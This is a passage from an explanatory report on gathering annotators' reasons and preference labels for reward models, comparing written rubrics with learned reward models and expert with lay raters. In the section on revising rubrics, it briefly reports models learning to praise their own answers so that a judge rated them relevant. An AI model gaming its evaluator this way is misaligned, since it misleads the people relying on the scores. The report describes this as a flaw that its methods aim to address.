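In other tasks, annotators have judged more accurately when asked for reasons. In the main experiment by Kutlu and colleagues, individual workers judged relevance correctly 65% of the time when they gave only a label and 80% when they also had to paste in an excerpt. The researchers did not use the excerpts in this comparison, so the gain came from asking for them. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per judgement with an excerpt and 27 without. A majority vote of five labels without excerpts was correct 84% of the time, but takes about 135 seconds of work.

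We cannot tell from the experiment whether explaining made people judge better. Workers chose which tasks to do, and the pay was the same, so careless ones may have avoided the version that looked like more work, as Kutlu and colleagues acknowledged. They did find a similar improvement among experienced and inexperienced workers, which rules out the possibility that the excerpt task had simply attracted more experienced people.

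The time needed also depends on how annotators are asked for reasons. Sullivan and colleagues found that labelling and highlighting together took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, and highlighting evidence for both sides took 3.8 times as long. They concluded that highlights have to be more useful than the extra labels annotators could produce in the same time. Someone judging relevance has often already found the decisive passage and only needs to copy it, whereas highlighting a film review means going back over the whole text.

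The evidence that a web page is relevant is on the page, so asking workers for an excerpt makes them read it. People explaining their judgment of a jam's taste have no such evidence to point to, so they have to come up with something that sounds sensible. Asking for reasons is therefore more likely to help when annotators check facts or instructions, and more likely to do harm when they judge humour, tone or prose.

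Giving a reason after labelling an item cannot influence that label unless the form lets annotators change it, so asking afterwards is safer for matters of taste. But annotators soon learn to expect the question, and may start to prefer responses that are easy to defend. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that having to justify a judgement is most likely to make people think carefully if they learn of the requirement before forming an opinion and do not know what their audience wants to hear. Annotators usually do know this from the guidelines.

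### Criteria that form during labelling

All these instruments assume that annotators start with a criterion, but annotators often work it out as they label. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling to Facilitate Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, called this concept evolution. Suppose someone is sorting web pages by whether they are about travel, and has to decide for the first time whether a page that sells suitcases counts. If they say yes and later decide that shops do not count, their labels will be inconsistent, even though each reason they gave may have been true when they gave it.

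Kulesza and colleagues built a tool that let people group similar items within each category and attach a note to each group. Someone unsure how to label suitcase shops could group them together and later relabel them all at once. People labelled more consistently with this tool than with an ordinary one. The groups are also a kind of rationale, because they show which distinctions a person found necessary.

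*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar process in people evaluating language models. Nine practitioners used a tool that helped them grade a model's outputs and turn their criteria into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade, but changed them as they graded. They added requirements when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model tended to do. The paper calls this criteria drift. Nine people are too few to show how common it is, but it would plausibly happen to anyone who writes a checklist before reading many responses.

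The reasons an annotator gives on the first day and in the third week are therefore likely to describe somewhat different criteria. Recording when each reason was written makes the change visible. It also helps to have annotators label a practice batch, revise their criteria, and relabel the batch before the main work begins.

### Reasons written by AI

Some annotators get a chatbot to write their reasons. The HelpSteer3 guidelines encouraged annotators to search the internet but prohibited them from using language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of the online workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts used a language model. In a later experiment with a similar task, the estimate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and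 paste, roughly halved that share. But workers asked not to use a model left more essential information out of their summaries.

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports a more recent figure. It surveyed people recruited through an online research platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Some people may not admit to this, and chatbots have spread further since, so the share could now be higher. A sentence explaining a preference takes less effort to write than a summary or an open-ended survey answer. Still, a project that collects thousands of free-text reasons should assume that AI wrote some of them.

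A chatbot given two responses and the annotator's label can easily write a good case for that label. Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, it is guessing at the reasons for a judgement it did not make. Its explanation may be fluent and describe the responses accurately but contain no information about the annotator. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI-written answers resembled one another more than human ones did, so AI-written reasons could make annotators seem to share criteria when the annotators do not. If the annotator consulted the chatbot before choosing, the label may also have come from the chatbot.

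Highlights and tick boxes take little effort, so annotators are less tempted to get help with them, although an AI agent that controls a browser can fill those in too. Researchers can tell from keystroke records that an annotator pasted a paragraph all at once, but not that they retyped one from another screen. A short question with a "can't say" option removes one of the main motives for getting help.

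### A worked choice

Suppose a housing charity wants a chatbot that answers tenants' legal questions. It plans to collect 6,000 preference pairs and have three annotators label each one. It wants to know whether annotators choose accurate answers or just long ones, and whether its guidelines leave out anything tenants would care about. Reading and labelling a pair takes two minutes, so the 18,000 labels will take 600 hours. If giving a reason made each label take 2.5 times as long, as in the highlighting study, asking for one every time would raise the total to 1,500 hours.

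The charity should start with free text, because it does not yet know what the guidelines are missing. Annotators label a practice batch of 200 pairs and write a sentence or two after each choice, with both answers still on screen. At five minutes a label, this takes 50 hours. If, for example, several annotators mention whether an answer tells the tenant what to do before a deadline, the charity adds this to the guidelines. The annotators then label the practice pairs again, in case their criteria have changed.

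In the main work, annotators fill in a short form after 2,000 of the 18,000 labels, without knowing in advance which ones. On it, they select the one passage that most influenced their choice. The form also has boxes for "something important was missing", "length", "tone", "other" and "can't say", and a button to report that it shows the wrong choice. Finding one passage is quicker than finding every relevant word, and for a legal question the passage will often be a statement that somebody can check. At three extra minutes each, the forms add 100 hours, bringing the total to about 750 hours, including the practice batch but not relabelling.

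The charity also needs to find out whether the form changes the labels, so it randomly selects a third of the annotators never to see it. Both groups label a set of pairs in which a housing lawyer has confirmed that the shorter answer is the more accurate one. If one group picks the accurate answer 60% of the time and the other 70%, the number of labels needed from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

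$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353.$$

The charity should collect somewhat more than this, because labels from the same annotator tend to be similar. If the annotators who see the form choose the accurate answer more often, the charity has good reason to show it to everyone. If they choose it less often, the charity should train its reward model on labels from the annotators who never saw the form, and use the reasons given by those who did only to improve the guidelines.

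## Deciding between written criteria and labelled examples

A project that has collected labels and the annotators' reasons for them can train on a rubric written from the reasons, or it can train a reward model on the labels and leave the criteria unwritten. The choice depends on how much of the preference anyone could write down. That may be more than the annotators say, because someone else may be able to describe the preference better.

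### Stating a preference or showing it

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared what people wrote about their preferences with what their choices revealed. Each of the 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a guaranteed payment and a four-in-five chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose for them, and could consult their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which were used to test the model's predictions. The model's choices could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

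With no information about the person, the model, Claude Opus 4.5, predicted 65% of the new choices. It predicted 71% from the written instructions and 74% from the 13 earlier choices, so the instructions gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the choices gave. Two earlier choices were enough for the model to predict as well as it did from the instructions, provided they came from the difficult questions or from those designed to catch departures from standard economic theory. With two choices from easy questions, it predicted only 68%.

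Ellis and Huang then had Claude write the instructions from each person's 13 choices. Predictions based on these instructions reached 73%, statistically indistinguishable from predictions based on the choices themselves. So most of what could be learned from the choices could be put into written instructions, and the participants had left some of it out. Effort may explain part of the difference, since Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the participants' averaged 239. The writer also matters, since GPT-5.4's instructions did no better than the participants' own when GPT-5.4 also made the predictions.

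People were poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one method predicted better, 56% chose that method, which is not significantly better than chance. A project would learn little by asking annotators whether a rubric or their labels represent them better.

Criteria for judging lotteries are unusually easy to write, because everything relevant is a number on the screen. There is no comparable list of what matters in a short story or a mathematical proof.

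### Three models of a group's preference

Spangher and colleagues estimated how much written criteria can capture in these harder cases. They assembled 2.8 million texts with 317 million recorded judgements, such as votes, acceptances and prizes, and divided them into 42 prediction tasks across seven domains: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. In one task, a model predicts which stories received more votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt. All the judgements come from ordinary life, and nobody asked the voters or editors for their reasons.

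For each task, the team built three models from the same training data:

- The program model uses only measurements that a computer program can make, such as whether a change to some software passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
- The criteria model adds written criteria, which a language model applies to each text. Among the strongest for stories were whether the prose reads aloud without stumbles and whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages.
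- The full model learns directly from the texts and labels. The team also trained a version that sees the criteria scores, and used whichever version predicted better.

The articulability gap is the difference in accuracy, measured by AUC, between the full model and the criteria model. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen winner higher than a randomly chosen loser. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect model.

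On story votes, the criteria model reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Guessing already gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured is

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%.$$

The program model reached 0.609, a share of about 37%. The denominator leaves out whatever the full model failed to learn, including individual taste and chance, so neither figure is a share of all the reasons people had for voting.

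### Searching for missing criteria

Such a gap could simply mean that nobody looked hard enough for criteria, so Spangher and colleagues ran four search algorithms. One gives a language model labelled texts and asks it for criteria that would predict the labels, then repeats this with the texts whose labels the current criteria fail to predict. The team also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They wrote each criterion both as a program and as an instruction for a language-model judge, and refined the wording until the judge applied it consistently. They did not use the labels in this refinement, so that a criterion about rhythm would still measure rhythm rather than whatever predicted votes.

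To estimate what the search had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many of the animals in the latest trap belong to new species, many species probably remain undiscovered. Here the species are criteria. If the search has raised the AUC by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of the proposals in the final round were new, the criteria still undiscovered should add at most

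$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu}.$$

For story votes, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, which gives 0.009. Even with that addition, the criteria model would reach only 0.674.

The estimate assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first, which can be wrong in early rounds. In predicting the BBC's most-read articles, the estimate after one round allowed for a further gain of 0.007, but later rounds added 0.018. By the third round, the estimate was comfortably large enough to cover the later gains. On story votes, a single overlooked criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search to close the gap.

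On story votes, most of the full model's advantage came from something the criteria had not measured. The team removed from the full model's score everything that the criteria could predict, and adding what remained to the criteria model raised its performance from 0.665 to 0.773. They also tried several other ways of combining the criteria scores, including decision trees and small neural networks. Accuracy did not improve, so the full model's advantage probably did not come from combining the same criteria better.

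### Results by domain and by task

For whole domains, Spangher and colleagues report that criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and academic peer review. The gaps were largest in creative writing and peer review. The figures below are for single tasks, one from each domain, and the articulated share is calculated the same way as for story votes.

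| Task | Program model | Criteria model | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on stories (creative writing) | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of papers (academia) | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes on answers (mathematics) | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Votes on jokes (humour) | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Most-read BBC articles (journalism) | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
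| Public comments that received an official response (law) | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Accepted answers on Stack Overflow (coding) | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |

The share can differ widely between tasks in the same domain. In mathematics, it was 74% for votes on answers but 90% for answers that won a bounty, a reward that one user offers for a good solution. Gaps were also generally larger for crowds than for expert curators.

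The BBC row is less certain than it looks, because the allowance for undiscovered criteria on that task was 0.065, which is larger than the gap. A longer search for criteria might therefore have closed the gap. The same was true of three other tasks.

Criteria such as misdirection did well on jokes, although the team had expected humour to be among the hardest domains to put into words. Programs did badly, because it is hard to write one that detects whether a punchline misdirects anyone. In mathematics, automatic checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept, because a correct proof can still be useless to that person. Criteria about clear and complete reasoning did better.

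### Spurious features

Part of the full model's advantage may also come from features unrelated to quality. A story might get votes because its author posted it early, and a model can pick up traces of this in the text. To find such features, Spangher and colleagues shuffled the words of each text, reasoning that a criterion that still predicts votes afterwards is probably measuring length or vocabulary. They also compared texts from the same period or on the same topic to see whether a feature's effect persisted. Finally, they asked a language model whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or only its circumstances.

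They tested the procedure by planting a false clue. They added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, and wrote a criterion that described the mark as "typographic closure after the punchline". Shuffling the words did not expose this criterion, but the other tests did.

On story votes, removing the influence of 70 suspect features lowered the full model from 0.792 to 0.737. If the criteria model stays at 0.665, the articulated share becomes

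$$\frac{0.165}{0.237} \approx 70\%.$$

If the full model scored 0.73, the share would be 72%, and the gap would shrink from 43% of the predictable preference to about 30%. The same correction has a larger effect on paper citations, where it raises the share from 58% to 82%.

These corrected shares probably overstate what the criteria capture. The suspect features for stories include short paragraphs and blank lines, and Reddit readers may really prefer short paragraphs. Removing a feature also removes any real quality correlated with it. In a fairer comparison, where both models can use the suspect features, the criteria model rises only to 0.69, about 0.10 below the full model.

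The correction matters most for the claim that gaps exist everywhere. Spangher and colleagues applied it to 13 tasks, and in ten of them the full model then did no better than the criteria model. They regard those ten results as uninformative because the correction is deliberately harsh. That is reasonable, but the evidence is still much stronger for story votes and citations than for most of the other tasks.

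### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues explicitly say they have not shown that the gap measures what Polanyi described, the things people know but cannot tell. They ruled out several other explanations, but nobody in the study tried to state the basis of their own judgement. Instead, algorithms found the criteria, and the result depends on how well language models applied them.

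On story votes, the team used five language models as judges, keeping the 45 criteria, the stories and the voters the same. The criteria model reached 0.619 with the weakest judge and 0.660 with the strongest, which are shares of 41% and 55% against the full model's 0.792. The team estimates that even an ideal judge would add at most 0.031 on any task, which would not close the gap on story votes.

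The method can also overstate how much criteria explain. One of the best criteria for jokes was how shareable the joke was. A language model that has read a lot of the internet may be able to guess that, but an annotator who wrote "people will share it" would have predicted the joke's success without explaining it. The method could also miss criteria that an experienced editor would supply, because no expert wrote a rubric for the study.

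Two people read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the criteria model did not. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or an original idea. These qualities can be named, but a judge given one story at a time cannot assess whether its idea is original. The full model was trained on thousands of other stories. None of the team's attempts to name what was missing, including one based on these readers' observations, closed more than 0.025 of the gap. The gap is therefore partly about information a judge needs before it can apply a criterion, which a longer rubric would not supply.

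An annotation project therefore can't use these figures to estimate its own annotators' self-report gap. Annotators might explain their choices well in a domain with a large articulability gap or, like the lottery players, explain them badly in a domain where the criteria are easy to write.

### Criteria recovered from labels

Researchers can also look for criteria in the labels that annotators have already given. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They represented the difference between the two responses in each pair as a list of numbers, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to re-describe each list using about four features from a fixed set of 32. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described the feature in words,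 for example "uses emojis". The team kept only the descriptions that another language model could use to recognise the feature in new pairs. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

Predictions from these features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, so the features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This is a good result for only four features per pair, but it does not set an upper limit on what criteria could capture.

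Movva and colleagues also compared the features with annotators' own explanations, which the team had not used to find the features. A language model checked 5,000 pairs and judged that the explanation matched at least one of the four features active in the pair in 60.4% of cases. When the team substituted four random inactive features, 33.3% of explanations still matched at least one, so many explanations must be general enough to match features unrelated to the pair.

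The comparison shows that annotators often mention real differences between the responses. It cannot show that those differences decided the label, because a feature counts as active whenever the responses differ on it, whether or not it affects which one wins. An annotator who chose an answer because it was longer, then cited its practical steps, would still produce a match if the answers differed in their practical steps. The swap test has the same limitation.

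A criterion recovered from labels can also be misleading. In one dataset, annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to prefer responses that mentioned environmental sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Hostility to the subject seemed an unlikely cause, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A rubric that penalised any mention of sustainability would mark down relevant answers when users asked about it, and a reward model could learn the same mistake without anyone noticing.

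Writing the criteria down at least lets the project team reject them. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request made a response 31 percentage points less likely to win, and voters often favoured answers to toxic requests. Researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained a reward model on the resulting data. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test (guessing would give 25%) and did not fall on other subjects.

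### Preferences the labels cannot show

The annotators' explanations in that comparison came from Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation. The team built it because labels can reveal a preference only if the responses being compared differ in the relevant way.

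Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every response in the dataset is secular, the project can't learn about this difference from the labels, however many people it hires. An annotator could still write "I would have liked it to mention my faith".

Zhang and colleagues found that this happens with everyday questions. They asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose between responses written to reflect different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. They also collected answers to the same questions from 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model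 in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

A reward model can therefore be accurate on such a dataset even when the dataset is missing important preferences. The articulated share would look high too, because neither the criteria nor the full model could capture anything about faith from the data. A project team should ask annotators what they would have wanted from a better response, then produce responses that differ in those ways before collecting more labels.

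### Rubrics as rewards

Developers who choose written criteria still have to turn them into a single reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and mark each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge then decided whether a response met each criterion. The reward was the total weight of the criteria the response met, divided by the weight of all the criteria so that every prompt was on the same scale regardless of rubric length. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

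These weights still allow very different answers to tie. Suppose a rubric for a tenant's question has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to state the deadline for replying to the landlord. An answer that omits the deadline but meets every other criterion scores 1.9 out of 2.9, and so does an answer that states the deadline and avoids the pitfall but meets no other criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge all the criteria, with the importance of each, and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed weights, but it leaves the judge to weigh the criteria against each other in a way that nobody has written down.

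One test of the method used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading rubrics written by doctors. A small model trained with direct scores from a judge scored 23.9%. It scored 35.9% when trained with rubrics that a language model had written from good reference answers, and 34.8% with human-written rubrics. When the language model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, the score was 32.0%. In separate experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria such as "response is concise" did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

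These results are good evidence that specific criteria help a judge. They are weaker evidence on whether to prefer criteria to labels, because the comparison did not include a reward model trained on human preferences. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, which may favour a model trained on rubrics. However, training on science rubrics also improved results on a multiple-choice test, though by less.

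### Revising a rubric during training

Someone writing a rubric in advance cannot anticipate everything a model will try once it has an incentive to score well. In one case, models learned to praise their own answers as highly relevant, which led the judge to rate them as relevant. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) revised the rubric during training. At each step, a language model compares answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight of these to the rubric for that prompt, which then determines the reward.

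In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and any answer that says the gas turns limewater milky gets full marks under the rubric. Two answers say this, but one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing them makes it easy to see that the rubric lacks a criterion for whether added information is useful.

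Rezaei and colleagues also derived a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. Let $g_U$ be the training update that the true preference would produce and $g_R$ the update from the rubric. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le S \, \lVert w_I \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total size of the weights on the missing criteria and $S$ depends on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, adding the first to the rubric cuts the limit by 60%. The proof assumes that the true preference is a weighted sum of criteria. If part of the preference cannot take that form, as the results on story votes suggest, adding criteria will not bring the limit to zero.

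On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, training on human-written rubrics raised a small model's win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%. Revising the rubrics during training raised it to 55.0%. After adjusting for answer length, the three figures were 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%. Most of the improvement was therefore associated with longer answers, even though people had written explicit criteria. A rubric does not protect against a preference for length if the judge is more likely to mark criteria as met in a long answer.

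The revision also used no human preferences. A language model decided which differences mattered, so annotators might not endorse the new criteria. A project could adapt the method by comparing pairs where its annotators' judgments conflict with its rubric.

Spangher and colleagues examined what might happen if a model were optimised towards criteria alone. They generated several stories for each prompt and had the criteria model and the full model rank them. On average, the full model's top-ranked story was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked story was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. The criteria model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the full model favoured rhythm, subtext and voice. No people judged these stories, and the team did not train a model on either ranking, so the results are only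 a warning about where optimising towards criteria alone would likely lead.

### When a rubric is enough

A project can measure its own gap with labels it already has. The housing charity from the earlier example, with 6,000 labelled pairs, could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 1,000 pairs before anyone writes criteria, and keep all the pairs for any one question on the same side of the split.
2. Ask housing advisers to write a rubric, then improve it using the remaining pairs. Annotators' reasons and the pairs on which the rubric contradicts the label are the best places to look for missing criteria.
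3. Have a language model apply the rubric, and have several people apply it to about 100 pairs as a check. Clear wording is no guarantee of agreement. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time.
4. Train a reward model on the same 5,000 pairs, and another on half of them. If the larger set gives clearly better accuracy, the reward model is still improving and the gap is probably larger than it looks.
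5. Compare the rubric and the reward model on the 1,000 pairs.

Suppose the rubric matches the annotators' choice in 70% of the pairs and the reward model does in 74%. Guessing would match 50%, so the rubric captures 20 of the reward model's 24 points above chance, or 83%. If the two disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs, the reward model matches the annotators on 120 of those and the rubric on 80. The 95% confidence interval for the four-point difference runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small.

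The charity should next read the 120 pairs that only the reward model got right. If the model mostly chose the longer answer, and a housing lawyer finds the shorter one more accurate, the charity should keep the rubric and distrust the labels. If readers can name something the rubric lacks, the charity should add it and test the new rubric on fresh pairs. If readers agree with the annotators but can't say why, the rubric is missing something that only the labels provide.

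The charity should not use a fixed gap size as its threshold. On a mathematics forum, Spangher and colleagues found a smaller gap for accepted answers than for votes. Yet when the models picked the best answer to a question, relying on criteria lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points for accepted answers and only one for votes. Small scoring errors matter more when the best answers have similar scores.

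A direct test is therefore worthwhile. The charity can generate eight answers to each of several hundred new questions and score them with both the rubric and the reward model. Whenever the two top-scoring answers differ, it can show both to annotators without saying which method chose which. A lawyer should check the same answers for errors. If annotators like the rubric's choices about as much as the reward model's and the lawyer finds no more errors in them, the rubric is enough. If annotators clearly prefer the reward model's choices and the lawyer has no objection to them, the charity can use the rubric to reject answers with legal errors and the reward model to choose among the rest. It should repeat the test after training, because the chatbot's answers will have changed and annotators' criteria may have changed with them.

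## Choosing expert or lay raters

The housing charity could recruit tenants, who know what kind of answer they can use, or housing lawyers, who know whether an answer is right. If it also wants raters to give reasons it can rely on, expertise could plausibly hinder or help. Practice makes judgement automatic, so an experienced lawyer may see at once that an answer is bad and have less to report than a trainee who worked it out in steps. But training also gives people names for what they notice, so the lawyer may be able to write "this confuses a notice to quit with a possession order" when a tenant could say only that something seems off.

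Most experts have had plenty of both practice and training, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### What experts leave out

Surgeons teach by talking a junior colleague through an operation, so researchers can count what they leave out. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, while each taught a colonoscopy to a trainee. The team told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then reviewed the films and questioned each surgeon about the decisions. From the interviews, the team compiled a checklist of 26 steps and 16 decisions, such as how hard one can push the scope without causing harm, and scored the films against it.

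| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The team concluded that the surgeons had lost conscious access to much of what they did. But the checklist came from interviews with the same three surgeons, which is evidence against the strongest version of that claim. Each step they left out while teaching was one that at least one of them could state when asked. Some omissions may also have had nothing to do with memory, since a surgeon whose scope passes easily has little reason to explain what to do when it sticks.

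*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how experts teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and interviewed three other surgeons to draw up a master list of 46 steps. The teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the points of clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions, although the list contained only five decisions. In later interviews, the same experts described an average of 44% of the list unprompted and 66% when the interviewer asked questions.

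Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described it from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Having instruments and visual aids to hand made their accounts of the steps more complete. One surgeon, picked at random for a structured interview with probing questions, gave a fuller and more accurate description than the other nine, who were just asked to describe the procedure. Because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the method and how much to the surgeon.

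Decisions are the part of the work most like labelling, so these results suggest that a specialist's rationale for a label may be incomplete. However, none of the three studies asked beginners to describe the same operations, so they show that experts omit a lot but not whether they omit more than beginners would.

Spangher and colleagues cite psychological research on clinical judgement, including Hoffman (1960) and Goldberg (1970), that found experts had poor insight into their own use of cues. Nisbett and Wilson, however, credited clinical psychologists with some insight because they had learned formal rules. The British family doctors were also well trained, but they did badly at recognising their own policies. A professional qualification is therefore a weak guide to self-insight. It is more useful to know whether the particular judgement follows a rule the expert learned in words.

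Expert labels can omit as much as expert explanations do. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers at a large US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools for radiology. Each tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in practice. Lebovitz and colleagues' explanation is that a label records a radiologist's verdict (know-what) but not the practice used to reach it (know-how). The label also omits any uncertainty about the diagnosis. A project that hires specialists only to click on the better answer will likewise record their choices but not how they made them.

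### A rule that experts had not written down

Hatcheries need to separate male from female chicks within a day of hatching, and professionals do it by glancing at a pinhead-sized bump inside the bird's vent. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five of these professionals, who put their best accuracy at over 99% and their top speed at about 960 birds an hour. They had needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and several years to learn the rare types. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), expert sexers say they often have no idea how they decide.

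Biederman had looked at published photographs of the bump on and off for almost two decades without finding what distinguished the sexes. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the bump bulges outwards in males and is flat or pointed in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that the shapes distinguished the sexes.

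To test the rule, they gave 18 photographs to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. The novices got about 60% right. Half of them then spent a minute reading a page that explained where to look and which shapes to look for. On a second attempt, this group scored 84%, while the other half scored 54%. The professionals scored 72% on the same photographs.

A minute's reading did not make the novices better chick sexers than a professional with 24 years' experience, since the photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and on a live bird a professional can press around the bump to change its shape. The mistakes are better evidence than the scores of what the novices learned. The correlation between novices and professionals over which pictures they got right rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it, so the two groups were then finding the same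 pictures hard. We would expect this if the page had given the novices much of the criterion the professionals used.

The professionals had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work, and none remembered seeing a diagram like the one in the experiment. Some did describe males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they had part of the vocabulary. The researchers worked out which part of the picture those words applied to and put the words and picture together on a page. So when experts on an annotation project say they "just see" which answer is better, someone may still be able to write the criterion down.

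The rule did not cover chicks whose bump had an unclear shape. Professionals matched these to types they remembered, and one claimed to know 45 types for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of rare types would have shortened the years of learning considerably. Annotation guidelines could similarly give a written rule for common cases and labelled examples for cases where the rule fails.

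### Practice without vocabulary

Many people drink wine regularly without learning to talk about it, which makes it easier to separate practice from training in wine drinkers. *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996) compared 39 novices, who drank red wine less than once a month, with 43 regular drinkers with little or no formal training and 25 experts, most of whom had worked in the wine trade. Everyone tasted a red wine and spent four minutes either describing it or solving a crossword. They then tasted four wines and rated, from 1 to 7, how sure they were that each was the original.

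The score was the rating for the right wine minus the average rating for the other three, so 6 was perfect and 0 meant the taster couldn't tell them apart. Regular drinkers scored about as well as experts after the crossword, but significantly worse after writing a description. Describing the wine made virtually no difference to the experts, and the novices, if anything, did slightly better.

Melcher and Schooler argue that the regular drinkers had developed a palate but not the vocabulary to describe what they tasted, and that writing a description made them rely on that weaker vocabulary. The experts were strong in both and the novices weak in both, so relying on words did neither group much harm. Consistent with this, the best predictor of recognition among people who had described the wine was their score on a short wine-knowledge quiz, while among those who had done the crossword, the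 best predictor was how often they drank red wine.

The effect appeared only in the first of two rounds, and the groups were small and based on people's existing habits. The experiment also tested memory for a taste, not judgement of its quality. Still, it suggests taking care with annotators who use chatbots every day and have firm opinions about their answers but have never had to edit or mark anyone's writing, because they resemble the regular drinkers. This is only an analogy, and in PRISM experience with language models had no detectable effect. But letting such people choose first and explain afterwards takes little effort.

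A specialist vocabulary is worth having if other people can use it. Melcher and Schooler cite a 1985 study by Lawless in which experts were better than novices at matching white wines to descriptions that other experts had written. In *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts*, 24 experts also described smells more accurately and consistently than 24 novices, and remembered wines better. But the experts' ability to name a smell was unrelated to their memory for it, so their better memory for wines does not seem to have depended on their vocabulary.

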